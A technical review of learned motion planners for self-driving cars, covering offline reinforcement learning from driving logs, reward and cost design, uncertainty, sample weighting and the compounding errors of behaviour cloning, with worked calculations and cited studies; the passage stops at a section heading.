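# Safety of Motion Planners Learned from Driving Logs: Offline Reinforcement Learning, Uncertainty and Caution

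## What a learned motion planner is and why caution is hard to learn from logs

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Engineers can write its rules by hand or train a neural network to plan from driving logs, which record what a car sensed and did and how nearby road users moved. Training from logs puts nobody in danger. However, almost every logged drive ended well, so the network has to learn when to slow down from recordings in which going faster rarely did any harm.

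### Between perception and control

Perception software turns sensor data into a description of the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians around the car, often with a forecast of where they will move. The planner uses this description to produce a plan, which a controller converts into steering, acceleration and braking. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) splits planning into three layers. Route planning picks the roads to the destination, behaviour planning decides whether to follow, change lane or yield, and trajectory planning computes where the car should be at each moment. Route planning does not depend on the surrounding traffic at each moment and is a mature commercial technology, so the open problems are in behaviour and trajectory planning.

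UniAD, a driving model whose networks lead all the way from camera images to a trajectory, gives a concrete case of what goes in and what comes out. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, removed UniAD's learned planner and put sixteen hand-written ones in its place, one at a time. In every cycle the planner received:

- the road users that UniAD had detected, with forecasts of their motion over 6 seconds
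- a bird's-eye mask of the drivable area and a prediction of which space other vehicles would occupy
- the speed, acceleration and turning rate of the ego vehicle, the car that the planner controls
- a command to go left, right or straight on

It returned six waypoints spaced 0.5 seconds apart, which amounts to three seconds of driving.

In a hand-written planner, a person has chosen how to search for a plan and how to score it. The best of the sixteen searched for a drivable path around standing obstacles, then adjusted steering and acceleration to minimise a penalty with terms for comfort, speed, distance from the path and closeness to other road users. If it brakes for no good reason, an engineer can look for the term responsible. A learned planner's rule is stored in network weights, which developers fit either to imitate recorded drivers or to earn reward. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty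 of Proposals?* (2025) distinguishes these two families. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a benchmark of compliance with road signs, reports that hand-written logic is easy to interpret but works badly in complex or unfamiliar situations, while learned planners are flexible but lack explicit adherence to traffic rules.

In the experiment with UniAD, however, nine of the sixteen hand-written planners outscored the learned one with identical perception. The test used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives, and the best hand-written planner raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. That planner completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which the learned planner hit a car, so planning was at fault in those 31 runs. The experiment tested only one learned planner, though, and another learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.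 Many developers combine learned and hand-written planning. *Mosaic* (2026) describes such hybrids as the most effective class of planner on nuPlan, a widely used simulation benchmark, and Hu and colleagues observe that learning mostly handles the upper-level decisions while conventional methods work underneath as a safety layer.

### A street scene in symbols

As an example, the ego vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian crossing. A van parked at the kerb just before the crossing blocks the view of the pavement behind it. Another vehicle, slightly ahead in the next lane, may cut in. The ego vehicle can keep its speed, ease off or brake.

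Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a policy to earn reward, describes such a scene in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state $s$ is everything that affects what happens next, including the neighbour's intention and any child behind the van. An action $a$ is what the car does in the next time step. The reward $r$ is a number that the designer assigns to each step. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained networks in a simulator where the same policy drives all the moving cars. Every 0.1 seconds the network picked one of seven accelerations, from −4 to 4 m/s², and one of thirteen steering angles. Reaching a waypoint added 0.25 to the reward. A collision at speed $v$ subtracted up to $1+0.1v$, and smaller terms covered factors such as comfort and lane position.

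A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from now to the end of the drive or of the planning horizon $H$:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{H}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r(s_k,a_k)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The action value $Q$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

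$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,\right]$$

A rough calculation with those two rewards shows that a dangerous action can have the higher value. Suppose that keeping speed reaches the next waypoint at once but carries a probability $p$ of a collision at 10 m/s, which has a penalty of 2. Braking avoids the collision and delays the waypoint by 3 seconds, or 30 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, braking is worth $0.25\times0.99^{30}\approx0.185$ and keeping speed is worth $0.25(1-p)-2p$. Keeping speed has the higher value whenever $p$ is below about 2.9%, or one collision in 35 such crossings. Nobody would call that careful driving, but the values are correct for the reward as written.

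Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard framework that holds these pieces together, the Markov decision process (MDP):

$$\mathcal{M}=(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},T,d_0,r,\gamma)$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The partially observable form (POMDP) adds observations $\mathcal{O}$ and an emission function $E$, because sensors do not reveal the whole state:

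$$\mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{PO}}=(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},\mathcal{O},T,d_0,E,r,\gamma)$$

| Symbol | Name | Reading in the street scene |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | states | every arrangement of road users, speeds and intentions, with or without a child behind the van |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | actions | the available combinations of steering and acceleration |
| $T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ | transition probabilities | how likely the neighbour is to cut in, or a child to step out, if the ego vehicle keeps its speed |
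| $d_0(s_0)$ | initial distribution | how often drives begin in each kind of traffic |
| $r(s_t,a_t)$ | reward | credit for progress, penalties for collisions and harsh braking |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor | the price of waiting |
| $\mathcal{O}$ | observations | what perception delivers: the van, the neighbour's position and speed, the road |
| $E(o_t\mid s_t)$ | emission function | the chance of each observation given the true scene; much the same picture whether or not a child stands behind the van |

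Driving is partially observable even on an open road, because no sensor measures what another driver intends. A common remedy is to treat the last few observations and actions together as the state, as *UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) does for a planner trained on logs. A short history can show that a neighbouring car is drifting towards the lane line, but it can't show a child who was hidden behind a van the whole time.

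### Why the training data are recordings

Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts, and the algorithm records what follows and updates the policy. In driving, the errors are crashes, and there are many of them because training takes an enormous amount of experience. Sisask and colleagues trained two networks, one on 57 years of simulated driving and the other on 630, and both still scored well below the best earlier system of their kind on standard test routes.

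A planner can learn by trial and error in a real car under close supervision. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a policy learned on a real vehicle while a human stood ready to take over. Its behaviour was highly random for the first 10,000 steps, and the human intervened often. Takeovers jumped again at around 50,000 steps, when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles entered the scenarios, but by 80,000 steps the car completed its route alone. This set-up can teach a route but is a poor way to learn about rare dangers, because the human is there to intervene before they play out. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAFER* that experience beyond competent driving is experience of failure, which should not be gathered on public roads. They stage failures in simulation instead, which avoids the risk on real roads, but simulated road users may not behave like real ones.

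Offline reinforcement learning avoids the trials altogether. The algorithm receives a fixed dataset of transitions,

$$\mathcal{D}=\{(s_t^i,\,a_t^i,\,s_{t+1}^i,\,r_t^i)\},$$

each holding a situation, what the driver did, what came next and the reward, where $i$ numbers the recorded examples. From these it must learn the policy that will earn the most reward in actual use, with no new driving during training. Behaviour cloning has a humbler aim. It trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions, and its small errors can compound as the car drifts into situations that the drivers never met.

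To do better than the recorded drivers, a policy must sometimes act differently from them. Levine and colleagues therefore describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if a driver had braked. Acting differently leads to distribution shift, in which the learned policy meets situations and actions distributed differently from those in the training data. Its estimates are trustworthy only within the support of the data, the range of situations and actions that the logs cover well enough to learn from.

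### Two kinds of uncertainty

A driver in the next lane may cut in or stay put. Diehl and colleagues use this case to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the unpredictability of the world. Ten thousand more recordings of lane changes would give a better estimate of how often drivers in that position cut in, perhaps three times in ten, but would not show what this driver is about to do. A planner can only keep both outcomes survivable, or wait for a further clue such as an indicator light.

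The crossing could instead be a junction whose layout appears nowhere in the logs, say one with five arms and a tram line through the middle. The planner's predictions would be unreliable there even if traffic were entirely regular, because nothing in training constrained them. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and recordings from that junction would reduce it.

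The van involves both kinds of uncertainty. No training set can show whether a child is standing behind it this morning, so for the planner that is a matter of chance. More data could, however, show how often children step out from behind vans near schools. A developer who has only a combined estimate of the two cannot tell whether to collect more logs or make the car slow down.

### How logs mislead at the crossing

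Suppose every driver in the logs passed such vans at 8 to 12 m/s. The logs then contain no evidence about creeping past at 3 m/s, or about accelerating to 16 m/s to get ahead of the neighbour. A trained network still outputs a value for both actions, and no recorded outcome corrects those values if they are wrong. As Qu and colleagues point out, a planner that picks the action with the highest value tends to choose actions that its model overrates. The algorithm also cannot collect the missing data itself. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes coverage in the offline case as inherited from whoever collected the data.

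Actions that do appear in the logs can also mislead a planner. Suppose a driver keeps speed beside a van that is about to cut in, and the van happens to give way. The log shows quick progress and no collision. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about turning at an intersection, where the same steering can end in a safe crossing or a crash depending on what the other drivers intend. A method that credits the action with the whole outcome learns to act as if other drivers will cooperate. Villaflor and colleagues call this "optimism bias". The problem is worse when collisions are rare. If keeping speed past the van leads to a collision once in 1,000 passes, a log of 500 such passes has a 61% chance of containing no collision at all, and in that log slowing down appears to lose time without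 preventing any collisions.

The child behind the van may not appear in the log at all. If she stays on the pavement until the car has gone, the recording is the same as one of an empty pavement, and the near miss appears in the training data as an uneventful pass.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 had much the same geometry. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV in front. A driverless Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone braked but struck her, causing minor injuries. The account gives no probable cause and does not attribute the crash to a learned planner. A recording of the street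 would have given little warning, since it would have shown a line of stopped cars until the child emerged.

### Pessimism and caution

In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism means ranking actions by a deliberately low estimate of their value where that value is uncertain. It is a remedy for epistemic uncertainty. Caution is driving behaviour that keeps room for bad outcomes, such as slowing or waiting. Pessimism sometimes, but not always, makes a planner drive cautiously. It does so, for example, when the unfamiliar action is to accelerate past the van.

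But the unfamiliar action may equally be the careful one. Suppose several trained networks give keeping speed an average value of 5 and creeping past an average value of 6. The standard deviation between networks is only 0.5 for keeping speed, which is common in the logs, but 3 for creeping past, which is rare. A planner that ranks actions by the average minus one standard deviation scores keeping speed at 4.5 and creeping past at 3, so it keeps its speed. This pessimism is designed to keep the car close to the data. If the data come from drivers who kept their speed and happened not to crash, the planner will keep its speed too.

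Villaflor and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that most offline methods use conservatism to discourage actions outside the training distribution. Their own planner instead applies it to unpredictable traffic, choosing the behaviour that does best in the worst future its model predicts. In the street scene, such a planner would brake for the cut-in even if the logs covered every action thoroughly. But it can guard only against futures its model predicts, and a model trained on logs without hidden children has no examples from which to learn to predict one.

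Regulators judge the car's behaviour rather than the estimate behind it. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened its own inquiry into the Santa Monica crash. As set out in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. Compliance with speed limits is only one part of the inquiry, so driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone is not enough to show that the car was appropriately cautious.

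Slowness alone is also a poor measure of caution. In the HUGSIM runs, all sixteen hand-written planners that Look tested collided less often per step than UniAD's learned planner, but fourteen of them drove more slowly and covered less of the route. In one scenario, where another car steered straight at the ego vehicle, the learned planner accelerated out of the way, while the slower hand-written one did not get clear in time.

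## Preparing the driving logs: observations, rewards and rare events

A raw driving log holds positions and speeds but no rewards, and it often covers more road users than a network takes as input. Before training, developers choose what the planner will observe, assign a reward to every recorded step and decide how often the planner will train on each step. These choices can prevent the planner from learning to be cautious. It cannot slow down for a road user who is missing from its input, and it will take any risk that the rewards make worthwhile.

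### What the planner observes

Because other drivers' intentions are hidden, a planner must in general take account of everything it has observed and done so far to act optimally, as *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) explains. That record grows with every step, so practical planners cut it short. The short history that Diehl and colleagues use as the state in UMBRELLA is an example of the nth-order history method, which keeps only the last $n$ steps:

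$$\tilde{s}_t=(o_{t-n},a_{t-n},\dots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning methods then apply. With steps of 0.1 seconds and $n=10$, the window covers the last second of a neighbour's motion, but not an indicator that flashed three seconds ago.

A longer window would capture the indicator, but it makes the good parts of different drives harder to combine. If one logged driver approached the crossing badly and passed it well, while another did the reverse, an offline algorithm can join the good approach to the good passage, even though neither driver did both. This works only if both drives went through the same state just before the crossing. *Offline RL with Observation Histories* (2023) shows that this "stitching" becomes very inefficient when the state is a history, because two drives that reach the crossing in identical traffic still have different pasts and so share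 no state where they can be joined. The paper proposes learning a compact summary of the history that keeps only what matters for choosing an action. For the neighbouring car, the summary might contain little more than the chance that it cuts in.

Developers also have to decide which road users to include. Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024), in *AD4RL*, built a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning on a partially observable formulation of motorway driving. The full state lists the speed, position and lane of every vehicle on the road, and the recorded stretch carried about 117 vehicles at a time, which makes 351 numbers. The planner observes far less:

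- its own speed
- the relative speed and distance of the closest vehicle ahead and behind in each visible lane
- the density of traffic in each lane
- whether each lane continues ahead

If the planner observes one lane to either side, its observation covers six vehicles and contains 19 numbers. The second car ahead is not included, so if that car brakes hard, the planner can respond only once the car in between reacts. The planner's networks also receive the current observation without any history. That observation gives a neighbouring car's lane but not its position within the lane, so the planner cannot distinguish a car drifting towards the line from one holding its course.

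Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, keeps the 16 nearest road users of any kind. On a crowded street, people standing on the pavement could take up all 16 places, leaving out a fast car approaching from a side road. Choosing road users by how soon they could reach the ego vehicle's path would avoid this.

The human-driving data in AD4RL come from NGSIM, a Federal Highway Administration project that recorded traffic on the US-101 highway. Lee and colleagues corrected errors in the recordings, converted them to the planner's observation format and computed a reward for each step. AD4RL has 19 datasets of about a million transitions each. Simulated drivers produced the other 18, and the human data are used only for the motorway scenario.

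After training on the human data, behaviour cloning averaged 1,202 points in simulation, and six other offline methods scored between 1,253 and 1,502. The best of these results overlaps with behaviour cloning's when the spread between runs is included. Copying a fully trained simulated driver gave 1,566. Human recordings are therefore usable for training planners, but these scores are total rewards and do not measure how often the planners crashed.

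### What the reward pays for

*DiDrive* is an offline reinforcement learning method for the CARLA driving simulator. Its reward function is typical in mixing progress, comfort and safety in one number. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiDrive*, add up six terms at every step:

| Term | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Speed | $v$ up to the desired speed $v_{\mathrm{des}}$, and $-(v-v_{\mathrm{des}})$ above it |
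| Lane | minus the distance from the lane centre |
| Smoothness | $-0.5$ times the sideways acceleration |
| Stopping | $-1$ if the car is nearly stationary and the vehicle ahead is more than 10 metres away |
| Collision | $-100$ |
| Leaving the road | $-100$ |

These reward terms do not penalise passing within centimetres of a pedestrian. The stopping term accounts only for the vehicle ahead, so a car that waits for a child at a crossing with no traffic in front loses a point at every step, as if it had stopped for no reason.

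The speed term discourages caution. If the desired speed is at least 10 m/s, slowing from 10 to 5 m/s loses 5 points a step, so 20 steps at the lower speed lose 100 points, as much as a collision. Those 20 steps probably last only about a second. In light traffic, Guo and colleagues report an average reward of 4,903 over an average distance of 286 metres. If speed is in metres per second, the speed term can reach that total only if each step lasts less than 0.06 seconds.

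Whether a collision also ends the drive changes the sum a great deal. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, slowing for those 20 steps costs about 91 points, and driving on at 10 m/s indefinitely is worth $10/(1-0.99)=1{,}000$. Suppose that keeping speed carries a probability $p$ of an immediate collision, and that slowing removes the risk:

| | Value of keeping speed | Value of slowing | Slowing pays if |
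|---|---|---|---|
| Drive continues after a collision | $1000-100p$ | $909$ | $p>91\%$ |
| Collision ends the drive | $1000(1-p)-100p$ | $909$ | $p>8.3\%$ |

In the paper's tests, a drive ends on success, failure or timeout, so a crash forfeits all later speed reward. That loss is ten times the explicit penalty, but the planner should still slow only if the risk of a collision exceeds one in twelve. For the planner to learn this, drives in the training data must also end at a crash, and Guo and colleagues specify that ending only for the test drives. A developer who stores a crash as an ordinary step, with more driving after it, trains the planner towards the 91% threshold, even if the simulator later ends drives at a crash.

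The penalty would have to rise to about 90,000 points to make slowing worthwhile at a risk of one in 1,000. However, Guo and colleagues warn that even a penalty of −100 tends to make offline training unstable, because it is rare and severe among many small rewards.

Changing the other reward terms can also reduce the penalty for caution. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios*, give the same speed reward anywhere between 8 and 16 m/s, so a planner can slow from 16 to 8 m/s without losing any of it. A step below that range still receives 0.84 points instead of 1.

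AD4RL has a penalty that applies before any contact. When the distance $d$ to the vehicle ahead falls below a safe distance $s^*$, which grows with speed, the reward includes

$$\min\left[0,\;1-\left(\frac{s^*}{d}\right)^2\right]$$

At half the safe distance this term is −3, and at a quarter it is −15. Short gaps occur in everyday traffic, so logs without crashes still contain examples of the penalty. But the penalty covers only vehicles ahead and, during lane changes, behind, so it would not penalise driving too close to a pedestrian stepping out from the kerb.

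### Collisions as a cost with a limit

A designer who puts collisions into the reward has to decide how much progress a crash is worth. Offline safe reinforcement learning avoids setting that price directly. It keeps a separate cost $c$ and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while its expected total cost stays within a limit $\kappa$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\kappa$$

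If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the drive, and nothing else has a cost, $\kappa$ is the highest crash probability the designer will accept per drive. Many algorithms solve the problem by subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward. They raise the multiplier $\lambda$ while the estimated cost is above $\kappa$ and lower it otherwise, so the algorithm, rather than the designer, finds the exchange rate between progress and crashes.

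Lin, Ding and colleagues (2023) used a different approach in *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*. Their planner, FUSION, is a transformer, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence. It takes recent observations and actions, plus two targets (the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed), and outputs the next action. During training it also learns to predict the coming observations, rewards and costs. Another training term encourages it to represent situations similarly if they lead to similar rewards, costs and next situations, so that incidental details of a scene matter less.

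The training data were 2,000 drives in the MetaDrive simulator by a hand-written driver model with varying aggressiveness. Lin and colleagues charged 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, either of which ended the drive, and 0.02 per step for each km/h above 40. For the competing methods with a cost limit, they set it at 1. They tested the planners once with the emphasis on imperfect training data and once in traffic 1.5 times as dense as in training:

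| Planner | Cost, imperfect data | Success | Cost, denser traffic | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSION | 0.52 | 90% | 0.90 | 82% |
| BCQ-Lag (adjusts a multiplier $\lambda$) | 0.89 | 79% | 6.22 | 39% |
| CPQ (penalises costly actions) | 1.05 | 0% | 0.71 | 0% |
| Behaviour cloning of safe drives only | 12.79 | 47% | 9.44 | 12% |

CPQ kept its cost low by staying near the start, so meeting the cost limit means little unless the car also makes progress. FUSION met the limit and made progress, and its advantage grew in denser traffic. The training term on similar situations contributed much of this performance. Without it, FUSION's cost in the first test rose from 0.52 to 3.46.

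A planner that never sped but crashed in every drive would have a cost of exactly 1 and would satisfy the limit. FUSION's success rate shows that at most 10% of its drives in the first test ended in a crash or off the road, so at least 0.42 of its cost of 0.52 came from speeding. The cost function also equates a collision with driving 10 km/h too fast for five steps. Separating cost from reward removes the need to weigh one against the other, but a designer who adds several hazards into one cost must still weigh the hazards against each other.

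Transformers that take a cost limit as input have a further problem. The developer enters $\kappa$ when the planner is in use, but few recorded drives have a total cost close to $\kappa$, so the network has seen few examples of how to act on that input. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first discard every drive whose total cost $C(\tau)$ exceeds the limit. They then add the unused allowance to the remaining cost $\hat{C}_t$ at every step of the others:

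$$\hat{C}'_t=\hat{C}_t+\big(\kappa-C(\tau)\big)$$

If the limit is 10, a drive with a total cost of 4 now starts with a budget of 10 and ends with 6 left, while its actions stay the same. The network learns to associate the limit with all the drives that stayed within it, including those whose total cost was far lower.

The method stayed within the cost limit in 35 of 38 simulated control tasks. The three failures were robot tasks in which the recorded behaviour that earned high rewards also had high costs. In the nine driving tasks, again in MetaDrive, it averaged 62% of the permitted cost and a normalised reward of 0.72. TraC, a competing method that sorts recorded drives into desirable and undesirable ones, averaged only 5% of the permitted cost but a reward of 0.35. TraC does worse by the constrained objective, because staying further below the limit earns no credit, but someone who wants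 a cautious planner might well prefer it.

Su and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability of staying within the limit:

$$\Pr[C(\tau)\le\kappa]\;\ge\;1-\exp\left(-\frac{(\delta-\sigma H)^2}{2HC_{\max}^2}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of one step, $\delta$ a safety margin and $\sigma$ the average error in predicting the cost of a step. The bound is of little use for long drives. With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a limit of 10 and a margin as large as the limit, it guarantees a probability of only 5%, even with perfect predictions. The proof also assumes that prediction errors stay small, an assumption that Su and colleagues acknowledge can fail in unfamiliar situations.

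Both methods learned from simulated data in which violations were common. In a human log without collisions, a cost that counts only collisions is zero for every recorded action, so the limit on cost never constrains the planner. The developer would have to assign a cost to something that ordinary drivers do, such as leaving short gaps.

### Giving rare moments more weight

Training normally draws recorded steps with equal probability. If one step in 10,000 shows an emergency, about one in every 20 training batches of 512 steps contains one. Guillen-Perez tested whether drawing critical moments more often makes a planner safer. All the planners used conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions unlike those in the data. They learned from over 100,000 scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, and then drove in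 1,000 other scenes in simulation.

The study compared three ways to score how critical a moment is:

- **Danger signs:** a weighted sum of jerky driving, converging road users, closeness to the road edge, distance from the lane centre and the number of road users nearby.
- **Disagreement:** the spread between the actions predicted by five small behaviour-cloning networks, each trained on a different 80% of the data. The score is the variance of their predicted accelerations plus the variance of their predicted turning rates.
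- **Rare actions:** how seldom the driver's combination of acceleration and turning rate occurs in the whole dataset.

Each score served in two versions. One draws single steps more often, and the other draws whole scenes according to their most critical moments. The collision rates were:

| Score | Weighting single steps | Weighting whole scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Danger signs | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement | 5.5% | 8.5% |
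| Rare actions | 6.5% | 9.0% |

With equal weights the rate was 16.0%, or 14.0% with an added behaviour-cloning term. The paper describes that term as part of every planner's training, so 14.0% is the fairer comparison. The drop from 14.0% to 5.5% is still far too large to be explained by which test scenes happened to be chosen, but the gap between 5.5% and 6.5% is only ten scenes. The best planner also left the road in 15% of scenes, so it was far from safe enough for real streets. The main text and the appendix give different training settings, such as 1 million versus 510,000 training steps, which makes the exact figures hard to reproduce.

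Guillen-Perez concludes that scores derived from data work better than human-defined danger signs, but the danger signs used were a weak baseline. Distance from the lane centre and jerky driving make up 87% of the human-defined score, and converging road users only 5%. The convergence measure multiplies distance by closing speed, so a car 100 metres away and closing at 2 m/s scores as high as one 10 metres away and closing at 20 m/s, although the first is 50 seconds from contact and the second half a second.

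The rare-action score has a more basic drawback for caution. It gives little weight to a driver who notices the parked van early and eases off, because gentle movements are common, and a lot to one who notices late and brakes hard. Training therefore emphasises emergency reactions more than the anticipation that makes them unnecessary.

Weighting can also distort the probabilities that a planner learns. Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in 3 times out of 10, and weighting makes the scenes with a cut-in appear three times as often in training. Cut-ins then occur in 9 of every 16 scenes, or 56%. The planner may drive more carefully as a result, but it overestimates the risk. Weights that depend only on what the planner could observe at the time, such as the disagreement score for single steps, don't change these probabilities.

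Zhang and colleagues applied much milder weights to a decision transformer, a network that learns to predict the recorded action from the recent past and the return that followed. They trained one such network as a teacher and measured the entropy $H_t$ of its predictions at each step, which is high when it spreads its probability over several actions. A second, identical network then learned from the same data with each step weighted by

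$$w_t=\min\left\{\frac{H_t^{\beta}}{\text{batch average of }H^{\beta}},\;1.5\right\}$$

The exponent $\beta$ is set so that the most uncertain step counts 1.3 times as much as the most certain one. The range of entropies used to set $\beta$ came from 400 simulated drives with the teacher, so the procedure needs a simulator as well as logs.

The test used a single simulated roundabout, and the training data were 5,400 drives by a tree-search planner, which tries out action sequences in simulation before choosing. With weighting, the collision rate fell from 6.00% to 1.25%, and the share of drives that reached the exit rose from 94% to 98.75%. The reported standard deviations fit 400 test drives per planner, which would mean 24 collisions without weighting and 5 with it. But they describe variation between drives, not between training runs, so some of the difference could be luck in training.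 Some doubt is also reasonable because the weights vary so little. At the entropies that Zhang and colleagues report, no step counts more than about 1.3 times the average, so the cap of 1.5 would never apply.

Zhang and colleagues describe their planner as choosing safer manoeuvres when its predictions are less certain. In their method, though, entropy affects only the training weights, not the choice of action on the road. Entropy from one network also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, because it is high both where the teacher has learned too little and where the recorded driver might reasonably have done either of two things. The weighted planner also drove slightly faster than the unweighted one, averaging 15.3 m/s. A planner trained by trial and error in the same simulator had a similar collision rate of 1.5%, but it often waited at the entrance even when there were large gaps, and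 it reached the exit in only 60% of drives.

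## Copying human drivers, and how the copy fails

Behaviour cloning needs no rewards or costs, so it works with any driving log, and the best imitation planners now rival hand-written ones on a standard benchmark. But a cloned network learns only what drivers did, and only in the situations they got into. Its typical failures follow from these two limits.

### Predicting the recorded action

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a typical set-up. Each training example holds an observation $o_i$ (one camera image and the car's speed), a navigation command $c_i$ (turn left, turn right or stay in lane) and the driver's action $a_i$ (steering, throttle and brake). The algorithm draws a batch of 120 examples, compares the network's action with the recorded one in each, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to shrink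 the difference. Over many batches it approaches

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell\big(\pi(o_i,c_i;\theta),\,a_i\big)$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how far apart the two actions are. Training stops once the error on two hours of held-out driving starts to rise.

Many logs record positions rather than pedal and steering inputs. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) therefore infer the steering and acceleration that would have moved a simple vehicle model along the recorded path. They sort these actions into 217 combinations, and their cloned network gives each one a probability. The loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)$, which is small when the network gives the inferred action a high probability.

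The choice of loss affects how cautiously the copy drives. Suppose that seven in ten drivers keep their speed past the parked van, the other three brake at 3 m/s², and nothing in the observation distinguishes the two groups. A network trained on squared error outputs the average, a gentle 0.9 m/s² of braking that no driver chose. One trained on absolute error, as in Codevilla and colleagues' work, outputs the median and keeps its speed. One trained on log loss learns the 70/30 split, but a planner that picks the most probable action from it still keeps its speed every time.

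A low prediction error is weak evidence that a planner is safe. The error is an average, so thousands of easy steps on an open road can hide a bad mistake at a crossing. It also covers only situations that the recorded drivers reached, but when the planner drives, its own actions determine what it meets next. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats low error on held-out logs as necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability.

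### How errors compound

Each small error can take a cloned planner further from the situations in the logs and make the next error more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

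$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $T$ is the number of steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the probability that the copy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits.

Take 90 steps, or nine seconds at ten steps a second, and an error rate of 0.001. The bound allows an extra cost of $90^2\times0.001=8.1$, against $90\times0.001=0.09$ if errors only added up. If a bad step costs 1, these figures are expected numbers of bad steps, and they depend on what happens after a mistake:

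| After a wrong action | Expected bad steps in 90 |
|---|---|
| One bad step, then normal driving | 0.09 |
| Three bad steps, then normal driving | 0.27 |
| No recovery, errors equally likely at every step | 4.0 |
| No recovery, all errors at the first step | 8.1 |

In the last row, an average error rate of 0.001 over 90 steps becomes a 9% chance of a mistake at the first step, which then spoils all 90 steps. The bound therefore describes the worst case and assumes nothing about the chance of recovery. At 1,000 steps it is no longer informative, because it allows every step to be bad.

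Driving is often more forgiving, because a car that is slightly off-centre can steer back. Ross and colleagues show that if a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the copy's total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. But this bound requires $\epsilon$ to be the error rate in the states that the copy itself reaches, and nobody can measure that rate from a log of someone else's driving.

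Later work shows that the growth can be slower or much faster. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that cloning with the log loss has only linear growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, one network serves for all time steps, and some setting of that network reproduces the expert exactly. Human drivers do not fit these conditions well. They do not always act the same way in the same state, and for an expert who acts partly at random, the quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. They also react to things that the sensors miss, such as a pedestrian's glance, and no network can reproduce a reaction to something absent from its input.

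Steering and acceleration are also continuous, so a copy almost never matches the expert's action exactly, and the error rate in the original bound is close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves and both expert and copy are smooth and deterministic. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning, so adding rewards to the logs does not remove the problem.

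This is again a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues identify ways to avoid it. Demonstrations that spread widely around the usual path limit the growth, as can policies that choose at random between distinct actions or commit to several actions at once. In a simulated test system, executing four or eight actions in a row reduced the error further than a randomised policy alone. On the road, however, committing to several actions delays the car's response. At ten steps a second, a car that commits to eight actions at 10 m/s travels 8 metres before it can respond to anything new.

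### Why an expert cannot correct the copy

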